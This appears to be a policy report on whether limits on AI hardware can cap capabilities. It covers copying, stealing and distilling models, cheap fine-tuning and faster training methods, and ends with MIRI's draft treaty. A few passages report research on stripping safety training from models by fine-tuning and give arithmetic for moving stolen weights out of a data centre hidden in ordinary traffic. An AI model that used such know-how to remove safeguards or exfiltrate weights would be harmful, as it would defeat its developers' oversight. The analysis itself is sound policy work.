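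The owner can still change a few things. The chip has some ordinary memory, which stores the text the model is processing and lets the owner adjust how much text it can process at once. The same memory can hold LoRA adapters, small sets of additional weights that modify a model's behaviour. A typical adapter for this model has about 42 million weights, or half a per cent of the model's total.

Any larger change would require ordering chips from a factory, which inspectors could notice more easily than a file copy. Inspectors would still have to decide which adapters to allow, since even a small one can change what a model can do or which requests it refuses.

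It isn't clear that the approach can work for frontier models. The HC1 is about as large as a single chip can be, yet it holds only 8 billion weights. DeepSeek-V3 would need about 84 chips of the same density, each with its own pattern of weights. According to Hardwareluxx's *Taalas HC1*, models of that size are beyond the present technology. Taalas planned a second model on the same type of silicon for the second quarter of 2026, and a new generation, the HC2, intended to run frontier models, for around the end of the year.

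The HC1's model was 19 months old when the chip appeared. Taalas wants to cut the time from finished model to finished chip to two months, but Hardwareluxx points out that preparing and checking a new chip normally takes several months. AMD, which evidently sees a market for the idea, announced on 6 August 2026 that it would buy Taalas. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) reported in October that AMD expected to complete the purchase by the end of the year. A commercial product can spread without a treaty, but this one would limit AI capabilities only if buyers gave up general-purpose chips.

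### Security fixes and signing keys

If nobody can update a piece of hardware, nobody can fix its flaws either. In 2018, researchers disclosed a flaw in the permanent start-up code of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch games console. The flaw allowed owners to run unauthorised software, and Nintendo could not repair it in the millions of consoles it had already sold. If a treaty's bandwidth limit depended on code like this, one published flaw could allow owners to remove the limit from every chip of that design. Similarly, a model built into silicon that turns out to give dangerous answers cannot be fixed unless an adapter can correct it.

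If the chips accept updates, the limit is only as secure as the private key that signs them. Hackers who broke into Nvidia in February 2022 demanded that it remove the mining limiter, and they published two of the certificates it had used to sign software. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used them to disguise malicious programs. In 2023 another group stole signing keys for more than a hundred products from the computer maker MSI. Some of the matching public keys were fixed in the hardware, so MSI couldn't easily replace them. Petrie's design has the same weakness, because it stores its public key in permanent memory. An owner can't substitute a different key, but neither can the authority if the private key is stolen.

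A government may be able to remove a firmware limit without stealing the signing key, by ordering the chipmaker to sign firmware that omits the limit. The Chinese government could give this order to Huawei, which signs the firmware for its own chips, and the US government could give it to Nvidia. A firmware lock therefore restrains a country mainly when someone outside its control holds the key, and a major power is unlikely to accept that for its most important computers.

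The parties could require a signature from each side on every update. This would prevent either side from unlocking the chips alone, but it would also let either side delay an urgent security fix, and each would want to examine the other's code before signing. A better compromise may be to put the limit in a small, fixed circuit and leave the rest of the firmware open to updates. Engineers can check a circuit of 40,000 transistors much more thoroughly than a whole chip, although a mistake in it would still be permanent.

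### Replacement and new production

Even a perfect lock affects only the chips that have it. If factories keep producing better chips, an owner can obey a ban on upgrades and still build a new data centre with the better chips. Suppose the world's total AI computing power doubles every year, which is probably slower than its recent growth. After three years, the chips that existed when the ban began would provide only an eighth of the total.

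A limit on the number of chips would not limit AI capabilities if owners could replace the chips with better ones. Firmage and Henry's *Vladivostok and Beyond* made a similar objection to a proposed missile agreement in 1975. The agreement would have capped long-range missiles and bombers at 2,400 for each side but hardly restricted their quality. Firmage and Henry calculated that the Soviet Union could replace most of its silo-based missiles with larger ones carrying several warheads each, so its land-based force could grow from 1,410 warheads to 6,700 or more without breaking the cap.

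AI chips improve faster than missiles did. Nvidia's 2020 A100 could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's racks about four and a half years later could perform 2,500 trillion. Performance doubled every year and a half, though part of the gain came from joining two large pieces of silicon in one package. Large cloud companies depreciate their servers over five or six years, which roughly indicates how long they expect to use them.

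Suppose, then, that a treaty freezes a country's stock at 100,000 H100s but lets the owners replace a fifth of them every year with the newest chip available. If the speed of new chips doubles every two years, the average speed after five years, relative to an H100, is

(2^0.5 + 2^1 + 2^1.5 + 2^2 + 2^2.5) ÷ 5 ≈ 3.2

The country still has 100,000 chips, but they do 3.2 times as much work. Counting TPP instead of chips would prevent this, because an owner would have to retire about two and a half H100s for each Blackwell chip. The owner would still save electricity and space.

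If production stopped, the stock would slowly shrink as chips failed. In Meta's Llama 3.1 training run, faulty GPUs or GPU memory caused 220 of the 419 interruptions, which is equivalent to about 9 per cent of the chips developing a fault each year. Not every fault destroys a chip, but if each one did, half the stock would be gone in a little over seven years. A halt would also block safeguards that have to be built into new chips, such as Petrie's licence locks. Negotiators might therefore prefer to let factories make one replacement of an approved design for each chip that an owner hands in.

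None of this would affect the fourth kind of upgrade, loading a better model. An owner with sealed, ageing, general-purpose chips could still do that in minutes if someone had trained such a model and the owner could get a copy.

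## How copying a trained model gets round limits on hardware

A trained model is a file, and people can use it without the hardware that produced it. Limits on hardware can therefore keep large training clusters out of a country without keeping out the models trained on them. The country can download published weights, steal private ones, or train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers.

### Months to train, minutes to copy

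Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with its weights in November 2025, has about one trillion weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that training it took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A single server with eight Nvidia H200s can run a copy. Running at 35 per cent of their peak speed, those eight chips would take about 48 years to train the model, even if they had enough memory.

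The largest training runs are far beyond what a single server can do. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though it labels the figure speculative. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about five and a half months to do that much computation.

Copying the result is quick. If each weight takes up one byte, one trillion weights make a file of 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second, the transfer takes

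8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. Links of that speed are ordinary in data centres. The file also fits on a drive small enough to carry in a pocket, whereas smuggling the chips for a large cluster would take many lorries.

### Storing weights with fewer bits

Owners can reduce the hardware a model needs by rounding its weights (quantisation). Many trained models have 16 bits per weight. Rounding to 8 bits halves the file size, and rounding to 4 bits halves it again. The table shows the file size and the smallest number of 80 GB H100s that could hold the file. A working copy needs some extra memory for the text it is processing.

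| Model size | 16 bits per weight | 8 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion weights (Llama 3.1) | 810 GB, 11 chips | 405 GB, 6 chips | 203 GB, 3 chips |
| 1 trillion weights | 2,000 GB, 25 chips | 1,000 GB, 13 chips | 500 GB, 7 chips |
| 2.8 trillion weights (Kimi K3) | 5,600 GB, 70 chips | 2,800 GB, 35 chips | 1,400 GB, 18 chips |

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, was by far the largest model with published weights at the time, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even so, three ordinary servers with eight H100s each could hold it at 4 bits per weight.

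Rounding reduces accuracy only slightly. Eldar Kurtic and colleagues reported in 2025 that, across more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models, versions in an 8-bit floating-point format did as well as the originals and versions with 4-bit weights came close. Accuracy usually falls faster below 4 bits. Developers can also prepare a model for rounding while they train it, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2 Thinking. That model's published file is about 594 GB, a little larger than you would expect from the table, because Moonshot kept some parts at higher precision.

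Regulators would have to allow for models stored at lower precision when they set limits on memory or pod size. If they based a limit on 16-bit weights, an owner could run a model four times as large by storing its weights at 4 bits.

### Open release

The simplest way to get a model is to download an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published the weights. The developer can attach a licence but can't recall copies already downloaded. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

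Open-weight models are usually somewhat behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and late May 2026 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag was six months when Epoch required the open-weight model to score strictly higher than that earlier leading model. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

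Epoch says the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. Leading companies also don't release all their best models, and the index leaves out models without enough public results. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that tests can overstate the gap, since testers often use open-weight models through hosting companies that may run them badly.

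The lag varies by skill as well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its research on the subject, reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. These figures don't measure how many chips a model needs. The page's most relevant finding on that question, from August 2025, is that models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. If that pattern continues, a mobility limit that exempts small devices would still let them run models that match the frontier of a year earlier.

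Someone still has to train each open-weight model, so a hardware limit could delay its release. But followers have needed much less computation than leaders. Epoch estimates that training took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and, speculatively, 6.6 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. A limit low enough to prevent GPT-5 could still have allowed a model almost as good, trained with about an eleventh of the computation. Better methods probably explain part of the difference, and learning from other companies' models may explain some of the rest.

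### Leaks and thefts

People have also taken weights that developers meant to keep private. In October 2022 intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells story and image generators, and the weights of its image model were soon circulating online. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA language models to approved researchers only, and about a week later someone posted the weights for anybody to download. In January 2024 a quantised copy of an older model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, under the name Miqu. Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked it.

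None of these was the leading model of its day, so they are weak evidence about how well the largest companies protect their best models. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks apparently came from people with legitimate access, so stronger defences against hackers would not have prevented them. Models are probably leaked or stolen more often than the public cases suggest, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice, and a government that steals a model has good reason to keep quiet.

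### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation requires only a strong model's answers to many questions, not its weights. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Companies that sell access to a model usually forbid customers from using it to train a competitor, but this is hard to prevent. Elon Musk testified in a California court that xAI had "partly" used distillation on OpenAI's models to train Grok, according to DSHR's Blog (2026).

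The most detailed allegations concern Chinese companies. In February 2026, the American AI company Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. None of the three companies had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar disclosure about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

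In late June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, according to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). In July, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model. China rejected this and insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) quoted researchers who saw no evidence for the claim, and some of them pointed to the model's own technical innovations.

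Anthropic then published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) in September, covering activity from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot alone, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. It alleged that Moonshot had secretly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude, presented the answers as its own, and trained on them. It accused DeepSeek and Xiaomi of similar conduct. Moonshot declined to comment and the other two did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis".

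The figures come from a company that competes with the accused, and outsiders can't check them. Even if they are right, they don't show how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models. If each of the 16 million exchanges alleged in February yielded 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. That could help a developer that already has a strong model, but it is far too little to train a model from scratch.

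Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. The same arithmetic only partly supports this. Training a model of V3's design on 32 billion tokens would also take about 0.2 per cent of the pre-training computation, which a small cluster could handle. But the developer first needs hardware to train the underlying model. It may also need a lot of hardware for reinforcement learning, where Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers.

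Chinese developers seem to be short of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Distillation may help such companies stay within months of the frontier, though nobody has measured how much it helps. Regulators would struggle to find out because they rely on self-reported figures, a practice Ansari criticises. For the same reason, they cannot check whether a developer has used distillation to get round a computing threshold.

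### Who makes a capability first and who has it later

The objection to technology-based limits is that a hardware limit can control who develops a capability first, but not who has it later. This objection applies if a copy or good imitation of the model becomes available to others and permitted hardware can run it. Most proposals deliberately allow permitted hardware to run finished models, as with slow-linked pods and chips that can run models but not train them. A chip with one model built into its circuits is an exception.

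The objection is strongest against limits on a single country. If the United States keeps large clusters out of China, American companies still train frontier models, and those models can leak or be used to train others. If a treaty prevented everyone from training models beyond some level, there would be no model beyond that level to copy.

Such a treaty would still have two problems. It could not recall existing models, which their owners could go on improving by further training. And one successful violation could have permanent effects. If inspectors found a secret cluster after it had finished training a model, they could shut it down, but its owner would have needed only minutes to send the weights elsewhere. Inspectors would have to find the cluster during construction or training.

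### Many copies need many chips

Defenders of hardware limits reply that someone who obtains a model still needs chips to run it, and more chips to use it more. Based on the earlier figures for Llama 3.1 405B, each H100 in a large pod generates roughly 60 tokens per second. Suppose a country wants to run AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, and each agent generates 50 tokens per second. A hundred agents would need about 80 H100s, and a million would need about 800,000. Newer models would need fewer chips because they activate only some of their weights for each token, but a million agents would still need about 10,000 times as many chips as a hundred.

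A shortage of chips could stop a country from using a copied model across its economy or running a very large automated research programme. It would also somewhat limit the quality of the model's work, because a model can often solve harder problems when it makes many attempts.

The reply is much weaker for uses that need only a few copies. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rent assumed earlier for DeepSeek-V3, $1,000 pays for eight chips for about two and a half days. No plausible limit on hardware would keep that much computing power away from a government or a criminal group.

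The reply also depends on a limit on the quantity of hardware. A rule that every pod must have slow outside links doesn't restrict how many pods a country may own, and each can run copies of a stolen model. To limit the scale of use, negotiators would have to combine a technology-based restriction with a cap on total computing power.

### Keeping the weights in a secured site

The other reply is to stop the weights from getting out. Scher and Thiergart suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that strong export controls and very strong security for weights might let the United States control frontier AI through domestic law, at least in the short term. They also see secured weights as a way to monitor how people use a model, since inspectors would only have to watch the data centres that held it.

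One way to make a model harder to copy is to limit outgoing data, because weights take up far more space than text. Anthropic introduced controls of this kind in May 2025. A pod of 128 H100s needs 17 kilobytes per second to output text. At that rate, transferring a file the size of Kimi K3 (2.8 TB at 8 bits per weight) would take more than five years.

Large sites are harder to protect this way because they legitimately send out much more data. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is equivalent to about 780 such pods and would send roughly 13 megabytes per second. A thief who used all of that capacity could remove the same file in about two and a half days. A thief who hid the weights in 1 per cent of the traffic would need about eight months, or four months if the weights had been rounded to 4 bits. Even that delay is useful, because if open-weight models remain about four months behind, the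 thief might do as well to wait for one. Operators could lengthen the delay by giving each pod its own limit instead of setting one for the whole building.

Limits on network traffic don't stop a technician from carrying the model out on a drive, so a secure site would also need to search people and control what equipment enters and leaves. Developers would have to keep fewer copies of the model and give fewer employees access to them. Recent Nvidia chips have a protected mode that can hide a model from whoever operates the machine, which would help when a developer uses someone else's data centre. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

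In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND described 38 ways to attack an AI developer and steal its model weights, and defined five levels of security. They concluded that nobody could yet reach the highest level, which was meant to withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. When Anthropic introduced its limits on outgoing data in 2025, it did not claim that its protections would stop a state programme aimed specifically at the company. These assessments may be out of date, but under a treaty between major powers, developers would have to protect their weights from such states.

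Even perfect protection against theft would not prevent copying through open release or distillation. A government would have to ban the open release of models above some level, and Chinese companies in particular have built much of their business on such releases. Distillation is even harder to prevent, because a model is only useful if its answers leave the site. The developer can screen customers, watch for suspicious patterns and withhold the model's reasoning, or it can keep its best model for its own staff and give up the revenue.

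## How fine-tuning and better methods raise capability on unchanged hardware

Even if nobody could copy or steal a stronger model, the models already on permitted chips would keep getting better. Their owners could train them further, connect them to other software, or let them work longer on each question. Researchers would also keep finding ways to train new models with less computation. None of this changes the hardware, so rules about how chips are designed, how they are linked or where they are located don't directly restrict it.

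### Fine-tuning on the hardware that runs a model

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so it needs as much memory as any other training. The common method described earlier needs 1,120 GB for a model with 70 billion weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs far less because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only an adapter, which corrects each layer's output. Taalas's chip accepts adapters of this kind.

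The saving comes from the form of the correction. The weights in one part of a layer make up a matrix, or table of numbers, with d rows and k columns. A full correction would need d × k numbers. LoRA instead multiplies a matrix of d rows and r columns by another of r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is a small number such as 16. The adapter then contains only

r × (d + k)

numbers. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, a rank of 16 gives 262,144 numbers instead of 67 million, or one for every 256.

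Adapters of this rank for all the main matrices in Llama 3.1 70B have about 207 million weights. Training them takes 3.3 GB of memory, at 16 bytes per weight. The original model, which stays frozen, takes 140 GB at 16 bits per weight or 35 GB at 4 bits, so the total can be under 40 GB, plus some working memory. An owner can therefore fine-tune the model on roughly the hardware that runs it, and a memory limit that allows running the model but blocks full training would not prevent this. Slow links between pods wouldn't prevent it either. At 1 megabit per second, the adapters would take less than an hour to leave a pod, while the whole model would take 13 days.

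Adapters also reduce the arithmetic in training. Ordinary training takes six operations per weight per token, two of which calculate the correction to the weight and are unnecessary for frozen weights. John Schulman and colleagues at the start-up Thinking Machines Lab reported in September 2025 that adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. In reinforcement learning, they matched it even at a rank of 1. They did worse than full fine-tuning when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity.

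Useful fine-tuning can also take very little computation. In January 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,000 worked solutions. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. On a small test, the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model solved 8 before the training and 15 after it. In 26 minutes, 16 H100s can perform at most about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to pre-train the model. However, the worked solutions came from a stronger Google model, and this figure excludes the computation that model required.

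### Suppressed ability and new ability

A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics. More likely, the training taught the model to make better use of what it had learned already.

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, which changes their behaviour but leaves most of the knowledge in the weights. In 2024 Dmitrii Volkov reported that he had removed the safety training from Llama 3 70B in half an hour on a single GPU. This doesn't make a model more capable than it was before the safety training, but regulators who tested only the safeguarded version would underestimate what it could do.

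Adding knowledge that a model never had is much harder. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data, then training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, and the filtering did not harm their other abilities.

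OpenAI tried both kinds of fine-tuning in August 2025, before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. Its researchers removed the refusals and then trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier that year. OpenAI was judging its own product, but the test at least measured how capable a determined user could make the model, which is what matters for a limit on capability.

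### Weights that resist modification

Fine-tuning would be less of a problem if developers could make weights that nobody could usefully retrain. One approach is to simulate attacks during training and adjust the model until they stop working. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that safeguards made this way survived thousands of fine-tuning steps. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning could defeat them.

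Filtering the training data has held up better, since an attacker has to supply the knowledge instead of uncovering it. But O'Brien's team trained each model on about 550 billion tokens, so 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of that, and a state could train on far more. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

These methods protect particular subjects. No published method stops an owner from making a model better at reasoning or programming in general, which is what a cap on frontier AI would need.

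### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

The largest post-training gains of 2025 came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Training makes reasoning that reaches a correct answer more likely, and over many rounds the model learns to write longer solutions and check its own work.

DeepSeek published the cost of one such run in *Nature* in September 2025. Reinforcement learning alone raised the DeepSeek-V3 base model's average score on the 2024 AIME mathematics problems from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The run took about 101,000 GPU-hours on 512 H800s, less than 4 per cent of the GPU-hours spent training V3, and cost roughly $202,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. The resulting model, R1-Zero, used the same chips and had the same number of weights as the base model.

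Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts, sometimes hundreds. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at solving problems it could already solve occasionally. But researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for longer on a wider range of tasks and reported that it solved some problems the original never did. If the findings of Yue's team hold for frontier models, a cap on pre-training would still limit what post-training can achieve. If longer reinforcement learning keeps adding abilities, the cap would have to cover it too, and some of it can be done on chips meant only for running models.

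### Tools and longer answers

Scaffolding can raise a model's capability without further training. It is ordinary software around the model that lets it search the web, run programs, keep notes and try again after a mistake. Moonshot reported that its open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking scored 23.9 per cent without tools and 44.9 per cent with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Web search can find some answers outright, so the second score partly reflects what is available online. Using tools also takes more computation per question, because the model reads what they return and may call them hundreds of times.

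An owner can also use more computation on each answer. Moonshot ran eight attempts in parallel and had the model combine them, which raised the score from 44.9 to 51.0 per cent for about eight times the work. Taking the most common of many answers raised R1-Zero's average on the AIME from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent. When Muennighoff's team made their model keep thinking past the point where it would have stopped, it solved 17 of the 30 problems instead of 15. The gains shrink quickly as computation increases, and a fixed number of chips can produce fewer answers when each one is longer.

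Researchers can compare these improvements by estimating how much extra training computation would have had the same effect. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinionated newsletter essay, collects such estimates. In a 2023 survey, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that most single post-training improvements were equivalent to multiplying training computation by between 5 and 30. A 2025 estimate put the equivalent figure for early reasoning models at about 10 on mathematics and science tests.

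Multiplying such figures together would be a mistake. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested a set of improvements to model design and training in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first one at a time and then all at once. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7 times, but the combined improvement was only 7.9 times.

### How fast training methods improve

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls each year. The term is slightly misleading, because most estimates also include gains from better training data. Three of these estimates differ widely.

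| Estimate | What falls | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | pre-training computation for a given error in predicting text, 2012–2023 | about 3 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | training computation for a given ability across many benchmarks, leaving out distilled models | about 6 times |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | least training computation behind any model that reaches a given benchmark score, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

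Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models. They measured only pre-training, so their figure leaves out gains from fine-tuning, reasoning and other later work. The estimate of 6 includes some of these gains because post-training raises the benchmark scores it uses. It also assumes that progress is equally fast at every scale of training, because there wasn't enough data to test that.

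The highest figures come from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence. Scher measured how quickly others can reach a capability with less computation once someone has achieved it. For each of a dozen score levels, he took the models that had reached it with less training computation than any before them and drew a line through them. The median line fell by a factor of about 16 (10^1.21) a year. A weighted average, using weights he chose himself, fell by a factor of 57 (10^1.76), which he rounded to 60.

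These lines rest on few models and short periods. The computation needed seemed to fall 30,000-fold a year at one score level, based on models released within seven months of each other, and only to halve at another, based on two models released a month apart. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which had used a lot of computation for their ability, made later models look too efficient. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the average fell to 44 times a year while the median stayed at 16. The reader accepted that those two models were not the main cause of the high estimate but still thought the method too sensitive, and noted that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks. Both agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catch-up progress. Scher forecast 20 times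 for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance of between 2 and 200.

Epoch AI's essay estimates progress of about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. In a simpler comparison that also points to fast progress, it notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on the MMLU knowledge test, which suggests a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. The statistical estimates treat all developers as equally skilled at any given time, and the essay reports Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

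The right rate of progress for judging a hardware limit depends on who is subject to the limit. The catch-up rate applies to a country under export controls, because its developers can learn from stronger models trained abroad. Under a worldwide cap, developers would lose that advantage once they had matched the best models that existed when the cap began, and further progress would probably be slower than the catch-up rate.

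### What happens to a fixed cap

If the gain is g times a year, then after t years a fixed amount of computation is worth

original amount × g^t

in terms of the methods in use when the limit began.

| Gain per year | Worth of the same computation after two years | Time until it is worth 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times as much | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 36 times | 2.6 years |
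| 16 times | 256 times | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 1.1 years |

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 6 each year, then after two years developers could stay under the cap and train a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP when the treaty began. Meta used about that much to train Llama 3.1 405B.

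The cap would still slow progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the computation used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain from better methods, the effective computation of those runs grows 15-fold a year. A cap on hardware would reduce that growth to threefold. If better methods gave a 60-fold gain instead, the cap would reduce growth from 300-fold to 60-fold a year, and few people would consider growth that fast to be capped.

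### Gains that appear only at large scale

These calculations assume that methods would improve as fast under a cap as they did without one. The main counter-argument is that past improvements depended on growing computation, so a cap would slow future ones.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the roughly 22,000-fold progress that Ho's team had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models, removed or replaced one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

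Much of the rest seems to come from a few changes that help more as computation grows. The most important was the move from LSTMs, which process text one word after another, to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Epoch AI interprets these experiments as showing that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Thirty times the computation had roughly quadrupled the advantage without any further algorithmic change. Another such change was a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text.

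Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of 3,360 times. Those two changes accounted for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. If developers had been unable to scale up, they would have missed most of that gain. The researchers conclude that limits on computation, whether from regulation or from shortages of chips or electricity, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress".

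The evidence is suggestive but thin. It comes from models with at most about 29 million weights, with trends extended by several orders of magnitude, and it doesn't cover better training data or post-training. Epoch AI points out in an essay that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which better data explains more easily than gains that depend on scale. A cap would also start from today's methods. At 10^24 FLOP, developers would keep nearly all of the Transformer's advantage and lose only the further gains that appear above the cap.

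In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a literature review and tests on a model with 165 million weights. Together, three improvements that work at any scale made training about 3.5 times as efficient. Improvements that need large amounts of computation could multiply efficiency by 10 to 50 or more, and he attributes perhaps 99 per cent of the historical gain to them. Many looked useless or even harmful in small experiments, so a researcher with little hardware might have discarded them. He expects hardware controls to slow progress by making such discoveries harder, but not to stop it.

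An experiment that needs little hardware can produce a method that is valuable at scale. The researchers who introduced the Transformer in 2017 trained their published models on eight Nvidia P100s, which together are less than a fifth as fast as one H100. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examined 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated that developers could have made half of them with no more than eight H100s, though the other half may have been more valuable. Still, a hardware cap that allowed useful AI services would leave researchers with far more than eight H100s.

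### The MIRI draft agreement

The most complete response to these problems is to limit research as well as hardware. Scher and three colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposed this in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft agreement sets four thresholds.

| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
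| Training a model | above 10^24 FLOP | banned |
| Further training of a model that existed before the agreement | above 10^23 FLOP | banned |
| Any training run | above 10^22 FLOP | advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Connecting or housing AI chips together | more than 16 H100s or the equivalent | only in declared, monitored sites |

The main ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3. The draft has a lower limit for existing models because 50 to 100 of them had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many had public weights. Governments can't recall those weights, but Scher and his colleagues think governments can prevent large modifications to the models.

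A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show officials the training code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only methods on an approved list. A new method in the code would be evidence that someone had been doing forbidden research. Smaller runs would need no permission.

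The cluster threshold supports the other limits by making large hidden runs slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few individuals could afford. At half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They would reach 10^23, the limit for existing models, in only about ten weeks, and reinforcement learning at that scale can add a great deal of capability. If the chips that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1-Zero ran at 35 per cent of peak speed, they performed about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, just over the limit. Repeated smaller runs on the same model could together exceed the limit, so inspectors would have to count them together.

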